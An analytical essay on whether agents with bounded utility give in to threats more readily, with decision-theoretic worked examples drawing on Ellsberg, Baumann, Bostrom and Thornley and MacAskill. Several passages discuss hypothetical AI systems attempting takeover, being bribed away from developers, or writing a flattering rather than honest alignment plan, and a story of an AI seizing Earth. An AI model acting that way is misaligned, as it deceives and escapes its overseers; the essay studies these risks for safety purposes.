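# Do satiable agents give in to threats more readily?

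## What a satiable agent is and how a threat works on it

A satiable agent is one whose utility from resources has an upper limit. Once it has enough money, land or computing power, more matters less and less to it, or stops mattering altogether. Some argue that such an agent gives in to threats more readily than one that always wants more, because it loses little utility by handing over resources, and that its frequent concessions invite more threats. Others argue that it does not, because it would also lose little utility if a threatener took or destroyed some of its resources, so it has little to fear. A third view is that the answer depends on credibility, meaning how likely the victim thinks the threatener is to act.

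An agent is anything that chooses among outcomes, such as a person, a firm, a state or an AI system. Its utility is a number for each outcome, higher for the outcomes it prefers. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's choices among gambles obey a few simple assumptions, one can pick these numbers so that the agent always takes the gamble with the highest expected utility (the average of the utilities, weighted by their probabilities). Analyzing threats requires this kind of utility because refusing a threat is a gamble.

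### Utility with a ceiling

An agent has resources w and gets utility u(w) from them. A linear agent, the comparison case throughout, values each extra unit equally, so u(w) = w. Most people's utility from money is concave, meaning that each extra unit adds less than the one before, or at most the same amount. Concavity also makes an agent risk-averse, so that it prefers $500 for certain to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing.

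Satiation requires a ceiling, a number that u(w) never exceeds however large w becomes. A concave utility function may have no ceiling. If u(w) = log w, each dollar adds less utility than the last, but going from $1 million to $2 million adds as much as going from $1,000 to $2,000, so utility grows without limit. A utility function with a ceiling also need not be concave below it. An agent that wants only a $500 ticket gets no more utility from having $499 than from having no money.

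An agent's utility can reach a maximum and stay there. Suppose an agent's utility rises in proportion to its money up to $1 million and is constant above that. The $1 million is its satiation point, and any money above that is its surplus. If the agent has $1.5 million, it can lose $500,000 without losing any utility.

Utility can also approach an upper limit without reaching it. For example, if u(w) = w / (w + 1,000), with w in dollars, the limit is 1. An agent with $1,000 has a utility of 0.5, one with $9,000 has 0.9, and one with $99,000 has 0.99. Economists more often use the constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) function, u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), which has the same general shape. Such an agent has no satiation point and so, strictly speaking, no surplus, because every extra dollar adds some utility, however little.

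The difference matters because only an agent whose utility goes flat can give up part of its surplus without losing any utility. In practice the distinction is less sharp. If such an agent does not know how much it will need, its expected utility keeps rising slightly as it gains more, like that of an agent whose utility only approaches a limit.

Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, calls goals with such a ceiling resource-satiable, and he thinks that some human values are highly so. The philosopher's paper is about what to make a future superintelligent AI want, and its pages also contain the opposite sort of goal: to compute as many digits of π as possible, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Goals like these absorb any amount of matter and energy. To show how far apart the two sorts lie, Bostrom imagines a paperclip-making AI that controls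 a hundred billion galaxies and trades some of them away for something else it wants. He piles up pessimistic assumptions about how much of the proceeds would go to human beings, and still arrives at a thousand galaxies for their exclusive benefit. (The formula he gives yields a hundred. For a resource-satiable species the slip hardly matters.)

An agent can be satiable in resources without being satiable in everything it cares about. A rich woman, for example, may not care about her next million but still care enormously about her daughter. Bostrom's proposal depends on this distinction. He describes an AI that wants at least one "cookie" in every Hubble volume, a region about the size of the observable universe. A cookie is a small object that takes very few resources to make, such as a particular data file. Once the AI has one locally, its own resources can do nothing more for this goal,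 but it still cares about regions it cannot reach. Bostrom calls such a value porous because it spans a great deal of space but leaves nearly all of it free for other uses. He points out that distant AIs could gain influence over this one with few resources, by making cookies in their own regions. He is discussing trade, but an AI that could offer to make a cookie could presumably also threaten to destroy one, and no amount of local resources would make up for the loss.

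Bostrom also suggests a mixed agent, which combines an open-ended goal with a porous one whose utility always lies between 0 and 1. Such an agent is insatiable in paperclips, for example, and satiable in cookies. In what follows, "satiable" refers only to resources, and the agent's other values have to be specified separately.

A satiable agent is also different from a satisficer, which takes the first option it finds good enough. A satiable agent still looks for the best option, but its utility function has a ceiling.

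### The parts of a threat

In December 1958 a grey-haired woman pushed a note through a bank teller's window in New York. She wrote that she had acid in a glass and two men in the bank, and that she would throw the acid in his face unless he filled a bag with fives, tens and twenties. The teller looked up, saw a glass of colourless liquid on the ledge, and gave her $3,420. (She dropped the bag on the pavement outside, and ran away when somebody tried to hand it back to her.)

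Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at Harvard, used this case in a public lecture in March 1959. The RAND Corporation reprinted the lecture in 1968 as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*. In Ellsberg's framework, the victim chooses whether to comply or resist, and the threatener chooses whether to accept the answer or punish.

A threat has four parts, which the robbery illustrates. The demand, c, is the money in the bag. The threatened harm, h, is what the victim loses if he refuses and the threatener carries out the threat. The credibility, p, is the victim's estimate of the probability that she will carry it out if he refuses. The fourth part is what she would lose by carrying it out.

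Once the teller has refused, throwing the acid gets the woman no money and a longer prison sentence. Ellsberg argued that a threat is inherently implausible because carrying it out is costly or even irrational, so the threatener's main problem is to make the victim believe it anyway. He listed four ways to do this. The threatener can bind herself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that she loses if she backs down, leave the victim unsure what it would be rational for her to do, or seem irrational. She might also really be irrational, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was.

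Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* covers much the same parts and adds the default option, which is what would have happened without the threat. The default separates extortion from trade. A baker who keeps his bread until you pay leaves you no worse off than if you had never met him, whereas the woman with the acid leaves her victim worse off. Baumann concedes that the notion is vague. One possible definition he gives is what a party would have done if it were simply maximising its own utility, but he admits that some cases, such as a law that punishes people who fail to help in an emergency, can be described either way. In the arithmetic below, the default is w, the position of a victim who is unharmed and has paid nothing.

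### The concession threshold

Suppose the victim faces a single threat and believes that payment ends it: the threatener takes the money, does no harm and does not come back. If the victim pays, it has u(w−c) for certain. If it refuses, it ends up with u(w−h) with probability p and with u(w) otherwise, so that its expected utility is

p · u(w−h) + (1 − p) · u(w).

Paying is better when u(w−c) is larger than this. Moving the terms around, that happens when

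p · [u(w) − u(w−h)] > u(w) − u(w−c),

or in other words when p is greater than

p* = [u(w) − u(w−c)] / [u(w) − u(w−h)].

This p* is the concession threshold. The numerator is the utility the victim loses by giving in, and the denominator is the utility it would lose if the threatener punished it. The victim gives in when it thinks the probability of being punished for refusing is above p*, so a victim with a low threshold gives in even when it thinks the threatener is probably bluffing.

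Ellsberg came up with this threshold and set out the details in the fourth of his lectures at the Lowell Institute in Boston, according to Casselman's column for the American Mathematical Society, *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*. Casselman reports that Ellsberg called it the "critical risk", using "risk" to mean a probability, as economists of the time did. Casselman illustrates it with made-up numbers for the bank teller. Resisting and getting away with it does him no damage, handing over the money does 20 units of damage, and resisting and getting the acid does 100. The critical risk is then 20/100, and the blackmailer has to push the victim's estimate of p above that.

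Casselman says that nobody can measure these quantities exactly in a real robbery. Ellsberg went further and concluded that successful blackmail is an art, outside the scope of logic, because the victim's estimates are subjective. That seems right about blackmail as a practice, but we can still use the formula to work out which of two agents would give in first if both faced the same demand, harm and odds.

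In Baumann's main example, Alice and Bob are linear agents who own $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that destroys everything Bob owns but costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 from him not to press it. Paying would cost Bob $1,000 and the button would cost him $10,000, so his concession threshold under the formula is 1,000/10,000, or 10%. If he thinks there is a 5% chance that Alice will press the button, refusing costs him $500 on average, so he should refuse. At 25%, refusing costs him $2,500 on average, so he should pay.

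If Bob refuses, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and gains her nothing, so she would not press it if she is self-interested and will never meet Bob again. If Bob knows this, he would keep his money. But if Alice has committed herself to pressing the button after any refusal, she gains $1,000 each time someone pays and loses $500 each time someone refuses. The threat is then worth making if more than a third of the people she threatens pay.

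Baumann then gives Bob a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of Bob's. If Bob is certain to press his button after Alice presses hers, the effect is the same as if her button cost her $2,500 and cost Bob $11,000 (assuming his balance can go below zero). Bob's concession threshold falls from 10% to about 9%, but Alice now needs more than 71% of Bobs to pay before the threat is worth making, up from a third. So an agent with a low threshold need not be threatened often. The threshold describes what a victim should do once threatened, and leaves out how the victim's habits affect the threatener's decision to make the threat. For example, it doesn't account for policies of refusal, which an agent adopts precisely to influence that decision.

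The threatener's attitude to risk could also matter. Baumann lists risk aversion among his less important factors and suggests that risk-averse agents may be slower to make threats, because both sides can lose a great deal in a high-stakes conflict.

### Why small utility stakes prove nothing by themselves

Satiability alone does not settle whether an agent will give in to a threat, because the size of a utility loss means nothing until we compare it with another loss on the same scale. A satiable agent near its ceiling loses hardly any utility by handing over money, but it may still refuse to pay if the threatened harm would lower its utility even less. Likewise, it may give in to a threat of small harm if paying would lower its utility by less still.

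If a utility function u is replaced with v = a·u + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number, the agent makes the same choices as before, among gambles as well as among certain outcomes. In the formula for p*, b cancels within each difference and a cancels between the numerator and the denominator, so the concession threshold stays the same. Casselman likewise says of his own figures that the 0 and the 100 merely fix the scale.

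Consider an agent whose utility from resources can never exceed 1 and which already has 0.99990. Giving in to a demand would lower its utility to 0.99988, a loss of 0.00002, and the punishment would lower it to 0.99980, a loss of 0.00010. Its concession threshold is the ratio of these losses, one in five, which is the same as that of the bank teller threatened with acid. The agent is therefore as willing to give in as the teller, even though both of its possible losses are tiny.

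A theory of threats needs more care when it compares the utilities of two different agents. One of Baumann's conditions for workable extortion is that the threat hurts the victim much more than the threatener. In the original example, with utility measured in dollars, it hurts Bob 20 times as much as Alice. Dividing all of Bob's utilities by a thousand would change the 20 to 0.02, although nobody would act any differently. Baumann addresses this by using utilities normalised to an agreed common scale, but somebody has to choose the scale, and a satiable agent can look fragile or indifferent depending on the choice. Another of his conditions needs no common scale. The victim must have little to gain if it refuses and the threat is not carried out, relative to what it would lose if the threat is carried out. For Bob, that is a gain of $1,000 against a loss of $9,000, or odds of 1 to 9, which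 is equivalent to his 10% threshold.

The shape of the utility function between w−h and w can change the threshold p*. A ceiling may flatten the stretch covered by the demand more than the stretch covered by the harm. In that case p* is lower than a linear agent's, and the satiable agent gives in at a lower probability of punishment. The argument that satiable agents give in easily depends on this being the usual case. The opposing argument concerns the denominator of p*: if the harm takes away only things that the agent hardly needs, the threatener has little to punish it with. Credibility enters only through p, which the victim compares with p*. If the demand and the harm both fall inside a true surplus, p* is zero divided by zero, so it is undefined, and the agent does not care whether it gives in, refuses or gets punished.

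## The case that satiable agents give in cheaply

The argument that satiable agents give in cheaply is about the numerator of p*, the utility that a victim loses by paying. Imagine a rich woman whose daughter is in the hands of a kidnapper. Her utility from money is w / (w + 1,000,000), so it can never exceed 1. The kidnapper wants $500,000. If he harmed the girl, the mother would lose 10 units of utility, ten times as much as all the money in the world could give her. (For simplicity, her utility from money and her utility from her daughter's safety just add up.)

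If the mother has $1 million, paying lowers her utility by 0.17, and her concession threshold is 1.7%. If she has $9 million, paying lowers it by 0.005, and her threshold is about 0.05%. If she has $99 million, paying lowers it by 0.00005, and her threshold is 0.0005%, or one in 200,000. At that level of wealth, she pays even if she is almost sure the kidnapper is bluffing. A mother with linear utility would lose as much utility by paying $500,000 out of $99 million as out of $1 million, so her threshold would not fall as she got richer.

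Every concave utility function with a ceiling gives the same result. Utility that kept rising at a steady rate would pass the ceiling, so the utility added by each extra dollar must shrink toward zero as the agent gets richer. The utility she loses by meeting any fixed demand shrinks too, while the harm to the daughter stays at 10 units. A victim who pays even when the threat has only a one in 200,000 chance of being carried out is worth threatening even for someone with little intention of carrying it out, so she should expect more threats than a linear agent gets.

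The part about the victim is valid because the kidnapper threatens something other than money. But many threats are against resources themselves, such as a racketeer's threat to burn down a shop or a government's threat to freeze an account. In these cases, the ceiling shrinks the denominator of p* as well as the numerator.

For threats of this kind, the argument tends to conflate two claims. The first, that a concave agent concedes more readily than a linear agent facing the same demand and harm, is true. The second, that an agent concedes more readily the closer it is to satiation, is true for some utility functions and false for others.

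### Concave agents and linear agents

Suppose the threatener demands $10 and threatens to destroy $100. A linear agent's threshold is 10%, the same as Bob's when Alice threatened to press her button. Paying the threatener is like buying insurance. A risk-averse agent will pay more than its expected loss to be insured, so it will pay the threatener at some probabilities below 10%.

The slope of the utility function, meaning the utility that each dollar adds, gives a proof. Let s₁ be the average slope over the dollars that the threatener demands, from w−c to w. Let s₂ be the average slope over the dollars that he threatens to destroy, from w−h to w. Paying costs the victim c × s₁ in utility, and the punishment costs it h × s₂, so

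p* = (c/h) × (s₁/s₂).

When c is less than h, the h dollars under threat are the top c dollars, which the demand would take, and the h−c dollars below them. If the utility function is concave, its slope never rises as the agent gets richer. The average slope over the top c dollars is therefore at most the average over the dollars below them, and so at most the average over all h dollars. That makes s₁/s₂ at most 1 and p* at most c/h, the linear agent's threshold. The two thresholds are equal only if the slope is constant from w−h to w, meaning the agent is linear over these stakes.

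This proof uses concavity but not a ceiling, so it also covers logarithmic utility. A logarithmic agent with $200 that faces the same demand and threat has a threshold of 7.4%. A ceiling without concavity does not guarantee a low threshold. Suppose the agent that wants only a $500 ticket has $505. It could not buy the ticket after paying $10 or after losing $100. Giving in is therefore as bad as being punished, so its threshold is 100%, and it holds out unless it is certain that the threatener will act.

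A concave, satiable agent can even have the same threshold as the linear agent. If its utility rises in a straight line up to $1 million and is constant after that, its threshold is exactly 10% at every level of wealth from $100 up to the satiation point. (Above that point it has a surplus, and the opposite argument begins to apply.) So to know how readily an agent concedes, we have to know how much its utility function bends between w−h and w, which we can't tell just from knowing that it is satiable.

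### Getting nearer to satiation

Three satiable agents facing a $10 demand and a $100 harm all differ in how their readiness to concede changes as they approach their ceilings. The thresholds below are this report's own calculations. The value of α for the CARA function, 0.01, comes from *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), where the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill use it as their running example. They argue that companies should train AI systems to be risk-averse in resources, so that people could cheaply pay a misaligned one not to rebel.

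The agent for whom the claim is true has quadratic utility. When it is d dollars short of its satiation point, its utility is d² below the maximum. Losing a further x dollars puts it (d + x)² below the maximum, which costs it x(2d + x). Its threshold is therefore

p* = c(2d + c) / [h(2d + h)].

At $1,000 short of satiation the threshold is 9.6%, close to the linear agent's. At $100 short it is 7%. At the satiation point itself d is zero, so paying lowers utility by 10², the punishment lowers it by 100², and the threshold is 1%. The threshold falls because the last few dollars before satiation are worth very little to this agent, while a $100 loss also takes away dollars it values more.

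For an agent with CARA utility, getting richer makes no difference. Losing x dollars costs it e^(−αw) × (e^(αx) − 1). Its wealth appears only in the first factor, which is the same for the demand and the harm, so it cancels:

p* = (e^(αc) − 1) / (e^(αh) − 1).

With α = 0.01, the threshold is 6.1% whether the agent has $100 or $1 million. At $100, paying lowers its utility by 0.039 and the punishment lowers it by 0.63. At $1,000, the agent already has 99.995% of the most utility it could get from money, and the two losses are 0.0000048 and 0.000078. Both are about 8,000 times smaller than at $100, but their ratio is the same.

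So the richer of these agents is no easier to rob. Thornley and MacAskill make a similar point about work, in response to the worry that a risk-averse AI will stop working hard for an extra dollar once it is rich. They reply that differences in utility imply nothing about how much effort an agent will make to go from $1,000 to $1,001. In later comments, Thornley describes their example AI as always wanting about $400 more than it already has and caring very little about any gain beyond that. An agent like this keeps wanting more money even as its utility approaches its ceiling.

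Now take an agent with u(w) = 1 − 1/(1 + w), which also approaches a ceiling of 1. Its threshold is

p* = (c/h) × (1 + w − h) / (1 + w − c).

At $100 the threshold is only 0.1%, because the punishment would leave the agent with nothing. It rises to 5.3% at $200 and 9.1% at $1,000, so the agent becomes harder to threaten as it gets richer, and its threshold approaches the linear agent's 10%. Even at $1,000, when it has 99.9% of its maximum utility, it gives in less readily than a logarithmic agent with $200, whose utility has no ceiling.

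What separates these three agents is their absolute risk aversion, which is how fast the slope of the utility function falls, as a proportion of the slope itself. If we call it A, then for stakes that are not too large the threshold is roughly

p* ≈ (c/h) × (1 + Ac/2) / (1 + Ah/2).

Since h is larger than c, a larger A means a lower threshold. The quadratic agent's A is 1/d, which grows without limit as the agent approaches satiation. The CARA agent's A is always α. The last agent's A is 2/(1 + w), which falls as the agent gets richer. So an agent gives in more readily as it approaches satiation if its absolute risk aversion rises along the way, and less readily if its absolute risk aversion falls.

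Absolute risk aversion also determines which bets people take, so we can use their betting to guess how they would respond to threats. Someone who becomes more willing to stake $100 on a slightly favourable bet as she gets richer has falling absolute risk aversion, and most people are probably like this. If so, the threat of a $100 loss should get less out of them as they get richer, relative to what a linear agent would pay, even if they are getting closer to having all they want.

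If an agent can reach a satiation point and its utility levels off smoothly there, the slope of its utility function must fall to zero within a finite distance. This requires its absolute risk aversion to become arbitrarily large near that point, as it does for an agent with quadratic utility. The claim that agents concede more readily near satiation is therefore most plausible for an agent just short of a satiation point it can reach. It is much less plausible for agents whose utility approaches a ceiling without ever reaching it.

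### Threats to take everything

So far the harm has been $100, regardless of the victim's wealth. If the threatener can instead take everything the victim has, the satiable agent does far worse.

Suppose a CARA agent with α = 0.01 has $800. In his comments, Thornley gives this agent's utility as 0.9997. A threatener demands $10 and threatens to take all $800. The agent prefers to pay if the probability that the threat will be carried out is above (e^0.1 − 1) / (e^8 − 1), or 0.0035% (about one in 28,000). A linear agent's threshold is 10/800, or 1.25%. If the threatener could take only $400, the thresholds would be 0.2% for the CARA agent and 2.5% for the linear agent.

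If the probability of punishment is p, the largest demand a CARA agent will accept is (1/α) × ln[1 + p(e^(αw) − 1)], and for a linear agent it is p × w.

| Probability of losing all $800 after refusing | Most the CARA agent would pay | Most the linear agent would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $570 | $80 |
| 1% | $343 | $8 |
| 0.1% | $138 | $0.80 |

When the threat has a 10% chance of being carried out, the CARA agent pays $570 of its $800. Paying leaves it with $230 and a utility of 0.90, while refusing gives it a 90% chance of keeping a utility of almost 1. Its first few hundred dollars provide nearly all its utility, so it will give up the rest to protect them.

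When the victim stands to lose everything, the claim about nearness to satiation also becomes true for every concave agent. As the victim gets richer, paying a fixed demand reduces its utility by no more than before, and usually by less, but it has more utility to lose if the threat is carried out. The numerator of p* therefore doesn't rise while the denominator does, so the threshold falls. Even for the agent with u(w) = 1 − 1/(1 + w), which became harder to threaten when the harm was fixed, the threshold falls from 0.1% at $100 to 0.0016% at $800.

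Part of this drop occurs because a richer victim has more to lose, whether or not it is satiable. The linear agent's threshold for the $10 demand also falls by a factor of 8, from 10% when it has $100 to 1.25% when it has $800. Over the same range, the CARA agent's threshold falls by a factor of about 1,700.

The result also depends heavily on α. Thornley and MacAskill consider a much less risk-averse AI with α = 0.000001, which is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing. If this AI has $800 and someone threatens to take it all, its threshold for paying $10 is 1.25%, the same as the linear agent's to two decimal places, because its utility function is almost straight over so small a sum. For the threshold to fall to 0.0035%, the AI would need to have $8 million, and the threatener would have to threaten all of it and ask for $100,000. So a ceiling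 on utility makes an agent pay at long odds only if the threatener can also make the agent poor by its own standards.

When the chance of a strike is one in 28,000, the case depends heavily on the assumption that payment ends the threat. A payment that left even a slightly larger chance of a strike would be worthless.

### Why a ceiling protects against bribes but not threats

An agent this close to its ceiling is hard to influence with bribes, but it still has a lot to lose from threats. The CARA agent with $800 has a utility of 0.9997, so no bribe can raise its utility by more than about 0.0003. Losing everything would lower it by 0.9997, roughly 3,000 times as much.

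Thornley and MacAskill argue that an outsider would find it hard to bribe a risk-averse AI away from its developers. If the AI thinks it has a 51% chance of getting $394 from the developers and at most a 50% chance of getting anything from the outsider, it stays with the developers even if the outsider offers the whole universe. For the same reason, Thornley says, an AI with $800 would attempt a takeover only if it thought its chance of success was above 99.97%. But an AI too cautious to risk its $800 for the universe will also pay a blackmailer $10 rather than risk losing the $800.

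Thornley has conceded something close to this in an exchange about how to get good work out of such an AI. Under his proposal, people would pay the AI $500 for a plan to align a later, more powerful system, and a bonus much later if humanity survived and approved of the work. A critic objected that the AI would accept a large chance of its plan failing to avoid even "very small threats" to the $500. For example, if it suspected people might mistake a good plan for sabotage, it would write a more flattering plan instead. Thornley agreed. With $500 the AI is 99.3% of the way to its ceiling, so the bonus can add at most 0.7%, and the AI will not propose any plan that carries a 0.7% risk of losing the $500.

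The critic was talking about accidental risks, but a deliberate threat would have the same effect. Suppose the AI is otherwise sure of its $500 and a large bonus, and somebody threatens to leave it with nothing unless it produces a bad plan and gives up the bonus. It gives in if it thinks the chance of losing everything by refusing is above 0.7%. It gives up no money it already has, and the threatener gets the bad plan.

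Thornley suggests that the developers promise the $500 almost regardless of what the plan contains, and perhaps pay less. He notes that the AI would still prefer $100 to a 63% chance of a successful rebellion. A smaller payment would also make the threat much less effective. With only $100 guaranteed, the AI is 63% of the way to its ceiling and the bonus is worth up to 37%, so it gives in only if it puts the chance of losing everything above 37%. In this case the agent nearer to its ceiling is easier to threaten, because it risks everything by refusing and gives up only the small amount of utility left below the ceiling by giving in.

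### Earlier statements of the argument

The argument seems to have no founding text. Several people have made the related point that it takes little to reach a deal with satiable agents, but mostly when discussing trade and cooperation. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, suggested that if nobody can make AI systems robustly safe, building ones whose demands people could satisfy with few resources might still reduce the risk. He reasoned that an AI weighs what it can expect from cooperating against what it can expect from aggression, including the chance of failing. An AI that needs few resources to be satisfied gains little from conquest, so a modest offer can be enough to keep it peaceful. Shulman was concerned with how much people would have to give the AI, rather than how much somebody could make the AI give up.

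Mako Yass comes closer to making this case in *All About Concave and Convex Agents* (2024), an essay about agents whose utility functions bend down or up. Yass writes that concave agents are easier to make shared plans with because they prefer stable conditions and "mind less having to share." Presumably they also mind less having to hand things over, but Yass does not draw that conclusion.

The essay contains a threat, but its target is a convex agent, which values each extra unit of resources more than the last. The agent has taken over all of Earth except one townhouse, where the last human lives with a bomb that would destroy the accessible universe. The human will set it off if the agent attacks. The agent calculates that an attack has a one in eighty billion chance of success, but it attacks anyway and the bomb goes off.

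Its behaviour follows from reversing the slope proof. If a utility function bends up, the dollars in the demand are worth more on average than the other dollars under threat, so p* is at least c/h. Yass's agent doubles its utility with every unit of resources it gains. If somebody demanded 10 units from it and threatened to destroy 100, its threshold would be 99.9%, compared with 10% for a linear agent. For the agent in the story, the townhouse is worth 300 more units of memory, and its threshold is so close to certainty that it would refuse if there were a one in eighty billion chance that the threat wouldn't be carried out.

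More recent writing on AI safety comes even closer to saying that satiable agents give in easily, though it too is mainly about inducements. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that AI systems which mainly want to do well in training often need so little to satisfy them that other people or AIs seeking power could easily win them over. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* repeats the warning, but adds that developers can make this harder by satisfying the AI first. This should make bribes less effective, since an AI that is already nearly satisfied has little left to gain. It does not obviously help against threats, because satisfying the AI also gives it more to lose.

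A commenter on Yass's essay suspects that concave agents may be less cooperative than Yass thinks, because some AIs might find it more reliable to kill all the humans now than to leave them alive and able to build the bomb. This raises a problem for the whole argument, because the arithmetic above lets the victim only pay or refuse. The CARA agent would spend up to $570 on anything that removed a 10% chance of losing everything. It would spend as much on a guard, a hiding place or an attack on the threatener as on paying the threatener, provided that these worked as reliably. A low concession threshold therefore means that the agent will act on threats that are unlikely to be carried out, but it will pay the threatener only when that is the cheapest way to be safe.

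## The case that satiable agents leave little to hold hostage

In *The Discourses of Epictetus*, the Stoic philosopher imagines an emperor who orders a senator to take off his broad-striped robe. The senator changes into the narrow-striped robe of a lower rank. When the emperor objects to that too, the senator strips down to a plain toga and then to nothing. Finally he offers up his body and asks why he should still fear the emperor if he can throw away even that on command.

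Most satiable agents are not so indifferent, but they have some of the same advantage. A threatener can punish an agent only by taking something it would miss, and an agent that already has enough misses less than a linear agent would. The denominator of p* is the utility that the victim loses if it refuses and the threatener acts. The smaller that loss, the surer the victim must be of punishment before it gives in.

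The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, points out that force works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, but coercion needs a victim that can feel pain or has something to lose. A driver can bully another driver into giving way by risking a collision, but he can't bully an unmanned vehicle. The threatener also has to know what the victim values, and giving in has to be less bad for the victim than the pain.

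A satiable agent has something to lose, but there are four reasons to think a threatener would have trouble getting at it. The agent can absorb losses out of its surplus, it can spend the surplus on protecting the little it needs, a threatener has to mount a bigger attack to hurt it, and the agent may not care about anything far away.

### Absorbing losses

Suppose an agent's utility rises by one unit per dollar up to its satiation point, S, and is flat above that. If it has w dollars, its surplus is s = w − S. Losing s dollars or fewer doesn't lower its utility, and losing a larger amount x lowers its utility by x − s.

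If the harm h is no larger than s, the threat has no force. The agent loses nothing by refusing, even if it is certain that the threatener will act. (If the demand is also within the surplus, paying costs it nothing either, and it might hand over the money just to get some peace. But the threatener can't count on that.)

If the harm is larger than s and the demand c is not, giving in doesn't make the agent worse off, but the punishment would. The threshold is then zero, so the agent gives in if there is any chance that the threatener will act.

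If both are larger than s, and c is less than h, the threshold is

p* = (c − s) / (h − s).

Subtracting the same amount from both c and h lowers their ratio, so the threshold is below c/h, the linear agent's threshold. This agrees with the slope proof for concave agents.

For an agent with $130 and a satiation point of $100, the surplus is $30:

| Demand | Threatened harm | Satiable agent's threshold | Linear agent's threshold |
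|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $20 | None, because the harm costs it nothing | 50% |
| $20 | $80 | 0% | 25% |
| $50 | $80 | 40% | 62.5% |

So both sides of the dispute are right in different cases. What divides them is whether the harm reaches below the satiation point.

The change at that point is abrupt. A threatener who can destroy $30 gives this agent no reason to pay. One who can destroy $31 can get $30 out of it, however unlikely he is to act. In general, if the harm is larger than the surplus, the most the agent will pay is s + p(h − s). Suppose a threatener can destroy $80, and the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that he will:

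| Agent's wealth | Most the satiable agent would pay | Utility it loses by paying that | Most a linear agent would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $8 | 8 | $8 |
| $130 | $35 | 5 | $8 |
| $170 | $71 | 1 | $8 |
| $180 | No reason to pay | 0 | $8 |

As the satiable agent gets richer, the threatener can extract more money from it, until its surplus covers the whole harm and the threat stops working. The agent's loss of utility shrinks throughout. At $170 it is a far better target than a linear agent, but it stands to lose much less utility. People disagree about whether satiable agents give in easily or have little to fear because some count the dollars extracted and others count the utility lost.

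Unlike a bluff, a harmless threat fails even if the victim believes it. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its instructions to a language model that acts for a threatened user. The instructions list several kinds of threat to ignore, and threats whose harm is too small are listed separately from bluffs and from threats that nobody could carry out.

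The argument so far assumes that utility is flat above S. An agent with CARA utility has no surplus, and its threshold for a given demand and harm stays the same however rich it gets. But one version of the argument works for every concave utility function with a ceiling, because it concerns demands for something other than money.

The rich woman from the kidnapping example gets w / (w + 1,000,000) units of utility from w dollars. A threatener now wants her to betray a friend, which would lower her utility by 0.01, and he threatens to destroy $500,000 of her money if she refuses. If she has $1 million, losing half of it would lower her utility by 0.17, so she gives in if she thinks the chance of punishment is above 6%. If she has $9 million, the same loss would lower her utility by only 0.005, so she refuses even if she is certain that he will carry out the threat.

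This reverses the kidnapping case. As an agent gets richer, a ceiling on its utility makes it easier to coerce if the threatener wants its money and threatens something else, but harder to coerce if he threatens a fixed amount of its money and wants something else. Neither result depends on the exact shape of the utility curve, so both are more secure than any result about threats to take money unless the agent pays.

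### Protecting a small core

An agent that needs little can use its surplus to protect what it needs. If it wants only that a particular data file exist, like one of Bostrom's cookies, it can hide copies in different places. If a threatener has a 10% chance of finding and destroying each copy, independently of the others, his chance of destroying them all is 0.1% with three copies and one in a million with six. A linear agent can't protect itself as easily, because it values everything it owns, including the money it would spend on guards.

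Copies help because any one is enough. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, study a contest on several fronts in which the defender has to win all of them and the attacker only one. They find that having many fronts puts the defender at a considerable disadvantage. Even if the defender is stronger on each front, its payoff is zero when there are many fronts, and in equilibrium it sometimes surrenders without making any effort.

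An agent whose needs take little to meet can still be easy to threaten if it has several essential ones, because it has to protect all of them. Somebody who needs insulin, a home and a passport can't make up for losing one of them by having more of another. By contrast, an agent with six copies of its file needs only one of them to survive.

Guarding something also shows a threatener where to aim. Epictetus advises striking a snake on the part it guards, and warns that a master will attack whatever part of yourself you choose to guard. Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* suggests that agents hide or misrepresent their values so that a threatener can't find the most effective threat. A satiable agent with a large surplus could also use some of it to guard a few things it doesn't care about, as decoys.

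A more serious problem is that money an agent can use to protect itself isn't surplus. If the agent with $130 needs $10 worth of guards, only $20 of its $30 surplus can absorb losses, and losing $25 to a threat would leave it less safe. According to *Can the AI be satisfied*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, even a superintelligent AI that only wanted one particular car to be red could always spend more energy making sure it was red and building defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue. The same page adds that an agent with many satiable preferences and a single insatiable one is insatiable overall.

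If more protection always helps a little, the agent's utility never stops rising with its resources. Whether getting richer makes the agent harder to threaten then depends on the curvature of its utility function. This matters more for an AI that can keep adding protection forever than for people, who eventually find more protection not worth the trouble.

### Making the attack bigger

When Alice pays $500 to destroy Bob's $10,000, she hurts him 20 times as much as herself. If her button destroyed all of her own money as well, the ratio would be 1, and Baumann thinks the threat would then lack credibility. If Bob needs only $4,000, he loses 4,000 units of utility when she presses the button, so the ratio falls to 8. If he needs only $500, it falls to 1.

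The ratio makes Bob look better protected than he is here. Pressing the button still costs Alice only $500. Her demand for $1,000 also falls entirely within Bob's surplus, so he pays if there is any chance that she will press it.

The surplus does set a minimum size for the attack. Suppose the victim thinks the threatener is 50% likely to act. To get $10, the threatener has to be able to destroy $20 of a linear agent's money, but more than $30 if the agent has a $30 surplus. To get $50, he has to be able to destroy $100 of the linear agent's money but only $70 of the satiable agent's. The satiable agent requires a bigger attack only when the demand is below p × s, which here is 0.5 × $30 = $15. Its surplus therefore protects it from threateners who can destroy $30 or less, but those who can destroy more can get more from it than from a linear agent.

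An agent can also use its surplus to make attacks less attractive. The preparations Baumann lists in *Factors of extortion scenarios* include strong counterthreats, alliances with other potential victims, and stocks of things that threateners can't use, such as knowledge. A satiable agent loses no utility by paying for these out of its surplus. But it has to do so before an attack, because any attack that hurts it will already have used up the surplus, and retaliating would then take money it needs. Baumann also warns that an agent building up counterthreats may look just like one preparing threats of its own.

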